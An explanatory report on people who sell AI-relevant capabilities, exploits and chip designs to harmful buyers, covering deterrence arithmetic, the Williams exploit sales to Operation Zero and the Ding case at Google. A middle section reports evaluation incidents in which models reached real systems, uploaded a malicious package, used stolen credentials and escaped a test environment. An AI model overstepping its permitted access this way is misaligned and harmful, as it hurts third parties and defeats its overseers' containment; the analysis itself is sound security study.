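# Selling dangerous AI capabilities: people who supply malicious actors for private gain

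## What the concern is and why one seller can be enough

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can break into computer networks and answer virology questions that once needed a specialist. Their developers limit who may use them and for what, and governments limit who may buy the chips that run them. Both sets of limits depend on the people who handle the models and chips. An engineer can copy a model's files, a contractor can lend out a login, and a distributor can send servers to an address other than the one on the invoice. The concern is that some of these people will sell what they hold or guard for private gain, and that a buyer will use it to harm others.

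In this report, a malicious actor is a person, group or state that intends to use a capability to harm others. Buyers are not malicious merely because a law or a company's terms exclude them, since many people pay for forbidden accounts to get help with their code. An insider is an employee, contractor or member of a supplier's staff whose job gives them access to what they steal or sell. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, locates the risk in trust itself, because an organisation gives someone access to things it values and the insider exploits that legitimate access, or intends to, in ways that could cause harm.

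People who hold this concern often say that humans are a weaker point than machines that act on their own. Some security specialists say something similar. "It's the humans that we need to watch out for," the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told CNN in a story that CTV News carried in August 2026, and Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike agreed that the people who direct AI tools are the bigger worry. But Etzioni and Meyers were talking about scammers and spies who use AI. The claim that sellers are a weak point is separate and harder to establish, because sellers may never touch a victim's computer.

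### Seller, broker and user

The trade involves a seller, who has the capability or controls access to it; a broker, who buys from one party and sells to another; and a user, who does the harm. One person can fill more than one role, and a short chain may have no broker. Distinguishing these roles prevents the common mistake of treating evidence about one as evidence about the others. For example, proof that an employee copied secret files doesn't mean that a hostile government ever ran them.

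Only the user has to be malicious. The seller may want only money and may deliberately avoid learning where the goods end up. That is easier when the sale goes through a broker, as it did when the defence-industry executive Peter Williams sold hacking tools to a Russian dealer. The defences against sellers, brokers and users also differ. An employer can watch its staff for potential sellers. Customs officers and prosecutors can pursue brokers under export controls, the laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers without a licence. Police usually reach the user only after the harm has happened.

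A sale matters most when it gives someone who intends harm an ability they could not have built themselves. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, describes how computers separated ability from skill. In 1998 seven hackers told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, which, if true, would have taken skill. Later "script kiddies" needed very little, because they ran attack tools that others had written. Schneier also notes that any doctor knows how to poison someone, yet murderous doctors are rare. He credits their long training, which teaches a code of ethics along with the knowledge. This explanation is speculative, since long training also weeds out impulsive people, but it does suggest why a market in ready-made ability, which lets buyers skip the training, could reach people whom the professions would have stopped.

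### What a seller can offer, and what anyone can take back

Five kinds of thing can change hands, and they differ in what happens after somebody discovers the sale.

| What the seller offers | What the buyer gets | Can anyone withdraw it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which the buyer can run without the developer's checks | No. The buyer can copy the file without limit |
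| Access | A login, an account or a key to a model on the developer's own servers | Yes, once the developer notices. Answers already given stay with the buyer |
| Trade secrets | Designs, code and training methods | No, though they lose value as the field moves on |
| Chips | The hardware that trains and runs models | Only by seizing them. A maker can refuse further shipments |
| Finished tools | An exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a device) or a ready-made criminal chatbot | In part. The copy remains, but the software's maker can repair the flaw, and a tool on the seller's server dies with the server |

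The widest gap is between selling a model's weights and selling access to it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) explains this gap using the API, which lets other software send requests to a model on its developer's servers. A developer that offers only an API can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are and cut off those who break the rules. Someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards. For example, the public could download the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and in early versions users could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

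A customer with access to a model can also copy its abilities permanently by collecting enough of its answers and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. Closing the account afterwards does not undo the copy, so the harm from a sale of access depends on how quickly the developer notices. If the weights are sold, the speed of discovery hardly matters. One copy in the wrong hands is enough to do the harm, even if everyone else who had access was honest.

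### The arithmetic of many insiders

Suppose that n people have access to something worth selling and that each of them sells it in a given year with probability q. The chance that a particular person does not sell is 1 − q. If the decisions are independent, the chance that nobody sells is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, and so the chance of at least one sale is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 1 in 10,000, which would make these people very trustworthy, the chance of a sale within the year is about 0.5% with 50 people and about 9.5% with 1,000. Adding years has the same effect as adding people, so 1,000 people over ten years give a chance of about 63%. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies the security of nuclear weapons, made the same point in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017), saying that betrayals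 that are improbable on any one day become probable over the years.

The value of q is a guess, and the result depends on it. Sagan mentions that 5.1 million Americans held security clearances in 2014. If 1 in 10,000 of them sold secrets each year, there would be 510 sellers a year, far more than the number of espionage cases American prosecutors bring. Some sellers escape notice and many cleared people know nothing worth buying, but the true rate for such a population may well be nearer 1 in a million, in which case 1,000 insiders would produce a 0.1% chance per year. AI companies differ from the military in ways that could raise q (more valuable secrets per person, lighter vetting) or lower it (staff with a great deal of money to lose). Because nobody has measured q, the formula is useful for comparing 50 people with 1,000 but makes a poor forecast.

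The formula's other weak spot is its assumption that people act independently. Colleagues share employers, grudges and recruiters. Layoffs or a collapse in the share price affect everyone at once, and a seller who gets away with it sets an example for others. Suppose q is zero in nine years out of ten and 1 in 1,000 in the tenth, so that the average is still 1 in 10,000. For 1,000 people, the chance of at least one sale is then about 63% in the bad year and zero in the others. That averages 6.3% a year, below the 9.5% that the formula gives. Shared causes therefore make a sale less likely in most years, but they make several sellers at once more likely in bad years, when the company is least able to cope.

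Nor is q constant as n grows. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding security forces at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly because every extra guard is another possible accomplice. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of that argument in which the chance of infiltration per guard rises whenever hiring outpaces the capacity to supervise. Security improved at first but declined before it reached the target, and managers who responded by hiring more guards reduced it further. The simulation uses assumptions rather than field data, so it shows only that the mechanism is coherent. Fast growth could plausibly raise q, though, because pressure to hire quickly may weaken background checks, as Bunn notes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). Sagan calls even good checks "snapshots, not portraits",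 because people change after they pass.

Bunn's main purpose, however, was to answer Sagan, and his best reply is that a larger staff lets a site require two people to be present wherever one could cause a catastrophe. If a sale needs two willing insiders out of 1,000, and q is again 1 in 10,000, the chance that two such people exist in the same year is a little under 0.5%, about the same as the chance of one seller among 50. They would still have to find each other. This protection depends more heavily than any other part of the calculation on insiders being independent of each other, which two friends with the same grievance are not.

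### When a sale pays

The formula treats q as given. Economists have a simple account of where it comes from. Gary Becker of the University of Chicago, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, treated offending as a choice that people make by weighing gains against expected costs. In its barest form, a sale pays if

G > p × F,

where G is the gain, p the chance of being caught and F the cost of the penalty to the seller, with prison and a lost career priced in money. If a buyer offers $1 million and the penalty is worth $10 million, the two sides balance at p = 10%, and deterrence needs a chance of capture above that. If the seller also forfeits the $1 million on capture, the threshold drops slightly, to one in eleven.

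If the buyer raises the offer to $5 million, the employer has to catch more than half of all sellers to deter the next one. Above $10 million no rate of detection is high enough, and a government that wants a frontier model's weights could easily afford that. F, the seller's loss if caught, is limited because a person has only one career and one lifetime to lose, and F falls if the buyer can offer a safe home abroad. In theory a legislature can make up for a low p, the chance of being caught, by raising F, which is cheaper than paying detectives. But people who like risk respond more to the likelihood of capture than to the severity of the sentence, and an insider who is ready to sell to a foreign broker may well like risk.

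The model leaves out several factors, including debt and grievance. Debt changes how much a sum is worth to the seller, so someone who owes $200,000 to a violent lender may sell for that amount and ignore a penalty that would frighten a colleague with savings. A seller with a grievance gains something besides the money. The decision also depends on the seller's own estimate of p, the chance of being caught. An insider who thinks no one reads the logs will sell even if the real chance is 90%, so secret monitoring catches sellers but does little to deter them.

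The inequality also leaves out the harm that the user goes on to do. A seller can receive $1 million for something that costs its victims $1 billion, and the price does not reflect their loss.

Sales of this kind have happened with technology more dangerous than any AI model has yet proved to be. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took designs for its centrifuges, the machines that concentrate the form of uranium needed for a bomb, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and a circle of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, trading through Dubai and making parts at a factory in Malaysia. Libya also received a warhead design. The trade ended after Western intelligence services infiltrated the network and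 officials diverted a ship carrying components to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, received a presidential pardon within days and spent about five years under house arrest. How far money drove him, and how much Pakistan's army and government knew, remain in dispute, so he is not a clear example of a lone employee selling for profit. But the network included all three roles and ran for well over a decade, and its founder received a light penalty. Libya gave up its equipment, but Iran kept the designs and continued building from them.

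### Incidents with no seller in them

Some of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 happened without a sale, a bribe or anyone with a motive. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, examined four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, the company was testing a model's hacking ability on an exercise from an outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models entered real organisations' systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described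 all this as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

Such incidents have occurred under more than one arrangement and at more than one developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported from its own work with Mythos 5, in which the testers had deliberately granted internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed a breakout by several of its models from an isolated test environment that same July. *I'm Sorry Dave* had already observed that the definition of an insider also covers AI if one replaces "person" with "entity". On that view, an AI system that can work around the clock is another insider that might betray its employer's trust.

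The models in these incidents differed from a human seller, who hides, has a purpose of their own, and looks for a way around whatever safeguards the employer sets up. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it judged that isolating the tests from the internet as planned would have prevented all four incidents. But the models were also at fault, not just the test setup. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time.

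The claim that sellers are a weaker point than autonomous machines is unproven, because ranking the two would require counts, and the counts are not comparable. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, eventually about 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. No company can search for sales that way, because sellers avoid leaving records. There is plenty of evidence of human misuse, but it concerns users, and a criminal with an ordinary account has needed no seller. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 across seven kinds of harm, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes criminal misuse as "already here". A more defensible claim is that sellers are a separate weak point that better-behaved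 models would not remove.

The two dangers also make each other worse. The Claude models in these tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released versions. Anyone who bought a model's weights could run it the same way, with no developer monitoring the transcripts.

### What a tool adds for an unskilled buyer

Another doubt is whether the model helps the buyer much. If it adds little to what a person could do with a search engine, selling it does little harm, even if the sale is improper. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides this question into three stages: whether a system could serve a given malicious use at all, how well it performs compared with other methods, and whether anyone has been observed using it that way. Much public alarm is based only on the first stage. Experiments can help answer the second.

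*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest physical test so far. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instruction in a laboratory on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference easily explained by chance.

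The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. In a pooled analysis, its estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case. The models tested are now well over a year old.

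AI appears to help novices more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The two studies seem to differ because laboratory work, such as pipetting and growing cells, takes practised manual skill as well as knowledge. Hacking doesn't require that manual skill, so the laboratory result gives little reassurance about the sale of cyber tools.

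The result may also not apply to the most likely customers, because somebody who can find a corrupt insider, agree a price and move the money is unlikely to be a beginner working alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that finds the evidence on novices mixed, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Trials with such people would reveal more about the likely buyers of an expensive capability. Cheap capabilities may have different buyers, but it is unclear whether sellers can offer them anything beyond the open-weight models that anyone can download.

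### The cost of stopping sellers

Every measure against sellers also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose to estimate it by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the legitimate uses. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more a measure affects misuse than legitimate use. It is the share of misuses caught divided by the share of legitimate uses caught by mistake, multiplied by the average effect on each misuse divided by the average effect on each legitimate use. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm the measure prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

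Suppose a company has a million customers, of whom 100 are malicious, and an average misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as an average use does good. The Value Ratio is then about 0.1. The company introduces a know-your-customer check, which establishes who customers are before serving them, as banks must do. If the check turns away 90% of the malicious customers and 1% of the honest ones, the Targetedness Ratio is 90, the product of the two ratios is 9, and the check is well worth having. If it still turns away 90% of the malicious customers but also 20% of the honest ones, the product falls to 0.45 and the company would do better without it.

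The same calculation applies to a company's staff. On the earlier assumptions, cutting the number of people who can copy a model's weights from 1,000 to 50 lowers the yearly chance of a sale from 9.5% to 0.5%. It also takes direct access away from 950 people, nearly all of them honest, some of whom need it to study the model's faults. Anderljung and Hazell raise a similar worry that society loses academics' scrutiny when developers close off their models. They regard limits on capabilities as poorly targeted and generally prefer to act later, by reducing the harm or punishing whoever caused it. They make exceptions when acting later does not work well enough, when the harm is very large, or when the limit barely affects legitimate use. Stolen weights fall under the first exception, because punishing the seller does not recover them.

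## The executive who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker

The executive sold exploits, and AI was not involved. This report includes the case because nearly all of it, from the first theft to the sentence, is on the public record, which is unusual for a trade that buyers and sellers both try to hide.

Peter Williams, an Australian, became general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds flaws in common software and writes exploits for them, including zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. It sells only to the US government and selected allies, whose intelligence agencies use the tools to spy on countries such as Russia. L3Harris created the unit in 2018 from two smaller companies, one of which had built the tool the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of a terrorist in San Bernardino.

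### Three years of sales

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which outsiders could not reach over the internet. But Williams had "super user" access, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, and could see all the activity, logs and data on the network, including the hacking tools. He copied code onto a portable hard drive in Washington and Sydney, moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to him or to the company.

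In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name "John Taylor" and wrote to Operation Zero, a brokerage in St Petersburg that buys and resells exploits. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the terms. The first contract was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, with further payments once the buyer had confirmed that the exploit worked and if Williams kept it working through software updates. He signed a separate contract for each of eight tools. One, in December 2023, promised $2 million, in line with a bounty that Operation Zero had advertised that September. In another he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Prosecutors say he chose this buyer because it paid the most. It is unclear whether the buyer ever knew who John Taylor was.

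These terms tied Williams and the broker together for years. An exploit loses much of its value when the software's maker fixes the flaw, so both men earned more the longer the flaw stayed secret. The terms also meant Williams had to stay in touch with his buyer, and each message and payment could later become evidence.

In a letter to the court, Williams said that he had been suffering from anxiety, burnout, years of depression and money troubles. He said this explained his poor judgement but accepted that it had not caused the crimes. His wife and brother described him as a sole earner worn down by travel and responsibility for his staff. Prosecutors pointed out that he had been paid more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025, including more than $775,000 in 2024. They argued that if he was short of money, it was because he had developed a taste for luxury. They counted about $1.3 million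 of indulgent spending, including more than $718,000 on holidays. His lawyer replied that the spending was meant to make up for Williams's absences from home.

Both accounts could be true. Either way, the case gives reason to doubt that well-paid staff with a lot to lose will stay honest. A background check at hiring would probably not have helped. Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's electronic intelligence agency, where he reportedly helped to vet security products for classified networks. He joined one of Trenchant's predecessors in 2016, and his wife said the change in him came about four years later. Sagan had this weakness in mind when he called background checks snapshots.

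### The inquiry that Williams oversaw

In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. The company confirmed that a broker outside the United States was selling part of one of its products, and it opened an internal inquiry, conducted by someone who answered to Williams. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network except a former employee who had improperly connected to the internet from an air-gapped device.

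In February 2025 the company called one of its developers to its London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. Instead, Williams told him by video call that Trenchant suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. The company seized his electronics and later fired him. He learned from colleagues that it also suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied this, telling the news site TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome. Prosecutors said that Williams did nothing while a subordinate took the blame for his conduct. It is unproven whether Williams steered suspicion towards the developer, and the court documents do not address it.

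CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reported that prosecutors have not accused Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing. Still, the arrangement was obviously flawed, because someone investigating a leak has to be free to suspect everyone with access, and few employees will start with the person who decides their pay. Seniority can weaken other safeguards too. For example, a two-person rule on copying might have slowed Williams down, but a general manager has much say over who the second person is.

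Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract for the eighth tool and sent the code to Operation Zero. Within days, on 2 July, he met the FBI, which he knew was investigating the theft. He had also just bought a $1.5 million house in Washington with a $300,000 down payment. At the meeting, agents asked how someone could have taken the code without setting off an alarm. He told them that an insider could download it from the secure network onto a portable device, which was what he had done.

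On 6 August the agents interviewed him again, at Trenchant's offices. For about an hour they asked what he knew about Operation Zero, and he feigned ignorance. Then they confronted him with receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts. He confessed, and Trenchant fired him the same day.

All of that evidence came from the selling. Williams could read his employer's logs and knew what its alarms would miss, so the theft was hard to detect, but he couldn't see what happened to the code after he sent it to Russia. The company first learned of the leak two and a half years after he approached Operation Zero, because a broker was offering its code for sale.

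### Sentence, sanctions and restitution

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets on 29 October 2025. On 24 February 2026, Judge AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, less than the nine years prosecutors had asked for. She also imposed three years of supervised release. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, she ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million along with cryptocurrency, the house, watches and jewellery. He faces deportation to Australia afterwards.

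His lawyer had argued for a lighter sentence, saying that the tools were commercial products rather than classified ones and that Trenchant could have sold them to anyone without the government's permission. The lawyer also said that Williams had picked the tools he thought "least likely to create harm", and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the broker would resell them to the Russian government. If prosecutors believed he knew, the lawyer said, they would have brought more serious charges.

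The last point may be legally correct, but it is a weak excuse. Operation Zero publicly advertised that its customers included the Russian government, so Williams could easily have found out.

On the day the executive was sentenced, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The five include a second exploit brokerage, with operations in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, and Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang whose ransomware attacks have hit American hospitals. The government based part of the action on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that allows sanctions on people who knowingly take part in or benefit from serious thefts of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*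 (2026) explains that this was the first use of the law.

The sanctions block any U.S. property of those named and generally forbid Americans to deal with them. They may have little effect on Operation Zero, a Russian company that pays in cryptocurrency and, as The Record reported, markets its goods to foreign intelligence agencies and to customers outside NATO. The effect on its suppliers could be larger. An American researcher who sells Operation Zero a flaw he found himself, rather than stole, now risks a penalty for breaking sanctions. *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale of U.S. Government*, a post by the forum user digicat, reproduces the Treasury's full announcement, in which officials said that Zelenyuk's firm had also sought ways to extract sensitive data that people upload to AI applications.

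The court did not decide restitution, the money an offender owes the victim, until May 2026. Prosecutors wanted $35 million. The court cancelled a closed hearing at which Trenchant and L3Harris were to argue their losses, and ordered Williams to pay the two companies $10 million. Zero Day reports total restitution of $11.3 million because it includes the earlier $1.3 million, which the Department of Justice describes as forfeiture.

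### What the sale was worth to him

| Sum | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Promised by the eight contracts | Up to $4 million | Contracts with Operation Zero |
| Received by Williams | About $1.3 million | Prosecutors' count of upfront payments |
| His pay from Trenchant, 2022–25 | More than $2.25 million | Prosecutors |
| Loss to his employer | $35 million | Williams's own estimate, for two of the eight tools |
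| Restitution ordered | $10 million | Court judgment of May 2026 |

Williams received less from the broker than from his employer over the same years. By his own estimate, his employer lost $35 million, about 27 times what the broker paid him. That figure is uncertain because it started as a guess he gave the FBI about two of the tools, and the companies' own evidence is sealed. The court's figure of $10 million is still nearly eight times what he received. Neither figure includes harm to people hacked with the tools.

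These sums can be put into Becker's condition. Williams lost his proceeds when he was caught, so for him a sale made sense only if

p < G / (G + F),

where p is the chance of being caught, G the gain and F the rest of the penalty. Let G be the $4 million he was promised. The smallest reasonable F is the pay he misses in prison, and 87 months at his 2024 salary comes to about $5.6 million. The sale then pays if p is below 42%. Adding the $10 million in restitution raises F to $15.6 million and lowers the limit to 20%. If G is only the $1.3 million that he collected, the limit is 8%.

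The restitution may overstate his loss, since he may never be able to pay it all. But the total also leaves out his career after prison, his separation from two young children and the misery of prison itself. So if Williams weighed gains against losses as Becker supposed, he must have put his chance of being caught over the whole three years at well below one in five. But he said he was exhausted, and he may never have made that estimate.

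The first sale is probably the best guide to what he believed, because he could still have stayed honest. The contract was worth $240,000 before any later payments. Suppose he expected to lose only three years' pay, at roughly $600,000 a year, if he was caught for a single theft. The sale would then have been worthwhile only if his chance of being caught was below about 12%. He had some reason to think it was, since he knew how to take the code without setting off an alarm.

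The eighth sale looks more reckless, but we can learn less from it. By June 2025 he had already made seven sales and would lose his career, his house and years of freedom if the FBI identified him. Another sale added little to that penalty, so $500,000 could seem worth taking even if he thought arrest was likely. Economists call this a failure of marginal deterrence. It suggests that heavy penalties deter people mainly before their first sale, and that an insider who has already sold has little reason to stop.

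### What happens after the first sale

During these years, Williams discovered that a broker in South Korea was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. He went on to sell at least one more tool. Operation Zero had probably resold the code, and the Treasury has since said that the firm sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it did not name. The public record therefore shows that Williams lost control of the tools, but it does not identify a malicious actor who used them.

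A possible answer appeared within days of the sentence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit for breaking into iPhones, apparently named Coruna by its developers. It contained 23 exploits arranged in five chains, each a set of exploits that together take over a device. Google's researchers saw three users in 2025. In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company used the kit against selected targets. In the summer, a group of suspected Russian spies planted it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked chosen visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were running it on a large number of fake financial websites. They attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, wherever its owner was, and looked for cryptocurrency to steal.

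The evidence that Coruna came from Trenchant is mostly second-hand. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools said anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security firm iVerify, told WIRED that the code had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other tools publicly attributed to the US government. Kaspersky (2026), the Russian security company, compared the code with that of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it had discovered on dozens of its employees' phones and disclosed in 2023. It concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the same framework and that the same author had written the core exploits in both. That supports the idea of a well-funded professional developer,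 but Kaspersky did not name Trenchant.

None of this shows that Williams was the source of the leak. Prosecutors refer to the stolen goods only as Items 1 to 8 and have never said whether any of them worked on iPhones. Coruna's code refers to Apple products released in late 2023, when Williams was in the middle of his sales, but that timing would fit equally well with another thief or a lawful customer who let a copy slip. Google's researchers call the kit's spread "unclear", and Schneier on Security treats the story of a sale to Russia as speculation. The kit could also have spread without being sold at every step. Google collected all five chains from the criminals' websites, and a capable hacker could presumably have done the same. The testimony of two insiders makes it plausible that Trenchant wrote the kit, but the rest of the path from Williams to the criminals is a guess.

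Whoever released it, Coruna shows how a capability can pass from careful users to careless ones. A government uses a fresh exploit sparingly, because each use risks revealing the flaw to the company that can fix it. Once the fix is out, that reason for restraint disappears. The exploit still works on phones whose owners have not updated them, and it is most useful to someone who wants to attack as many of those as possible. The first exploit that Google captured relied on a flaw that Apple had fixed more than a year before Google saw anyone use the exploit. Google's researchers suspect an active market in "second hand" exploits, which would let the first buyers recover some of their money. If so, Williams's attempt to choose the least harmful tools did little good, since the harm depended on buyers he would never deal with.

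Criminal use has continued to grow. According to SecurityWeek, iVerify called Coruna the first publicly observed mass attack on iPhones. In November 2026 Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, described an operation that buys online advertisements to deliver exploit kits from the Coruna family and from another, DarkSword, which nobody has publicly tied to Williams. Between May and November they linked it to more than 480 advertising domains and found targets in over 47 countries. Opening the page behind an advertisement on a vulnerable iPhone is enough to let the attackers take passwords, messages, photos and the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Pogorelec (2026), in *An Instagram ad was all it took*, reported the same month that leaked kits were reaching employees' phones this way. Owners can protect themselves from Coruna by installing Apple's updates.

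## Staff who took secrets from AI companies

Prosecutors have produced nothing like Peter Williams's contracts and payment receipts in the two most prominent criminal cases against engineers at AI companies. Linwei Ding copied Google's designs for AI supercomputers while he looked for work and investors in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Abdulrahman Alfozan, who worked at OpenAI, denies a charge of hiding a recorder in a room where its executives met. Nobody has shown that either man took model weights or sold anything to a malicious actor.

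### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains its AI models. Training a large model is split among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results quickly enough that few sit idle. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen files described Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

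At best, these files would save a rival time in building machines to train its own AI model. They did not contain the weights of Gemini, Google's model, so nobody could use them to run it. At the trial, the prosecution's experts thought the files would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years, but a defence expert found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild even parts of the system from them. Some files were probably more useful than others. Few startups could get Google's chips made, but ideas about scheduling and networking might also apply to Nvidia chips, which Ding and a Chinese partner at one point planned to buy.

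Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The Wire China's account of the trial dates the first batch, of 129 files, to 21 May 2022. The uploads continued until about April 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, and treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting had removed authors' names and folder locations, which the company's monitoring software used to identify confidential material.

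### A job offer and then a startup

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020, with little success. One company turned him down because he lacked experience developing graphics processors. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data-security startup that needed a chief technology officer. The copying began that month. In June Yuan offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,000. Prosecutors also alleged that investors were told Ding owned 20% of the company, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The salary comes to about $168,000 a year, probably less than Google paid him, so any large gain would have had to come from the shares.

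In August 2022 Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Google's intranet and asked him to tell the company's engineers about it. Ding put this off until he returned to China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job. He was partly right, since engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but a trade secret remains one even if somebody has memorised it. It is much harder, though, to prove that someone left with a memorised secret than to find 1,200 files in their account.

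Ding and Yuan failed to raise money, and Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 to start his own company, Zhisuan. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds startups. Prosecutors say he sent it a video that presented Google's technology as his own product. They also say he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee, and gave an email address that Ding controlled. The day before a planned reference call, he downloaded voice-changing software.

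MiraclePlus accepted Ding. Its standard terms were $300,000 for 7% of a company, which would value Zhisuan at about $4.3 million and the other 93% at about $4 million. Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November 2023, and in one slide he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

In a loose sense he sold Google's secrets, since MiraclePlus was paying for a share in a business whose main attraction was his claim that he could rebuild Google's system. But prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. Nothing in the public record suggests that Rongshu or MiraclePlus intended to use the technology to harm people.

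### Nineteen months to discovery

Google first became suspicious in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about employees, and the staff suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator called him by video. Ding, who was in China, said he was not looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Later that month Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer.

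He had also left his badge with an intern, who swiped it at the office to make it look like he was there. She testified that colleagues often did this for each other after Google began requiring people to return to the office. His laptop was meanwhile connecting from China, but nobody compared its location with the badge records.

At the end of December an outsider, whom The Wire China could not identify, told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google's staff suspended Ding's access within an hour. They searched his laptop's records and found the uploads, a little over 19 months after the first one. Ding had already resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his house on 6 January, the day before his flight.

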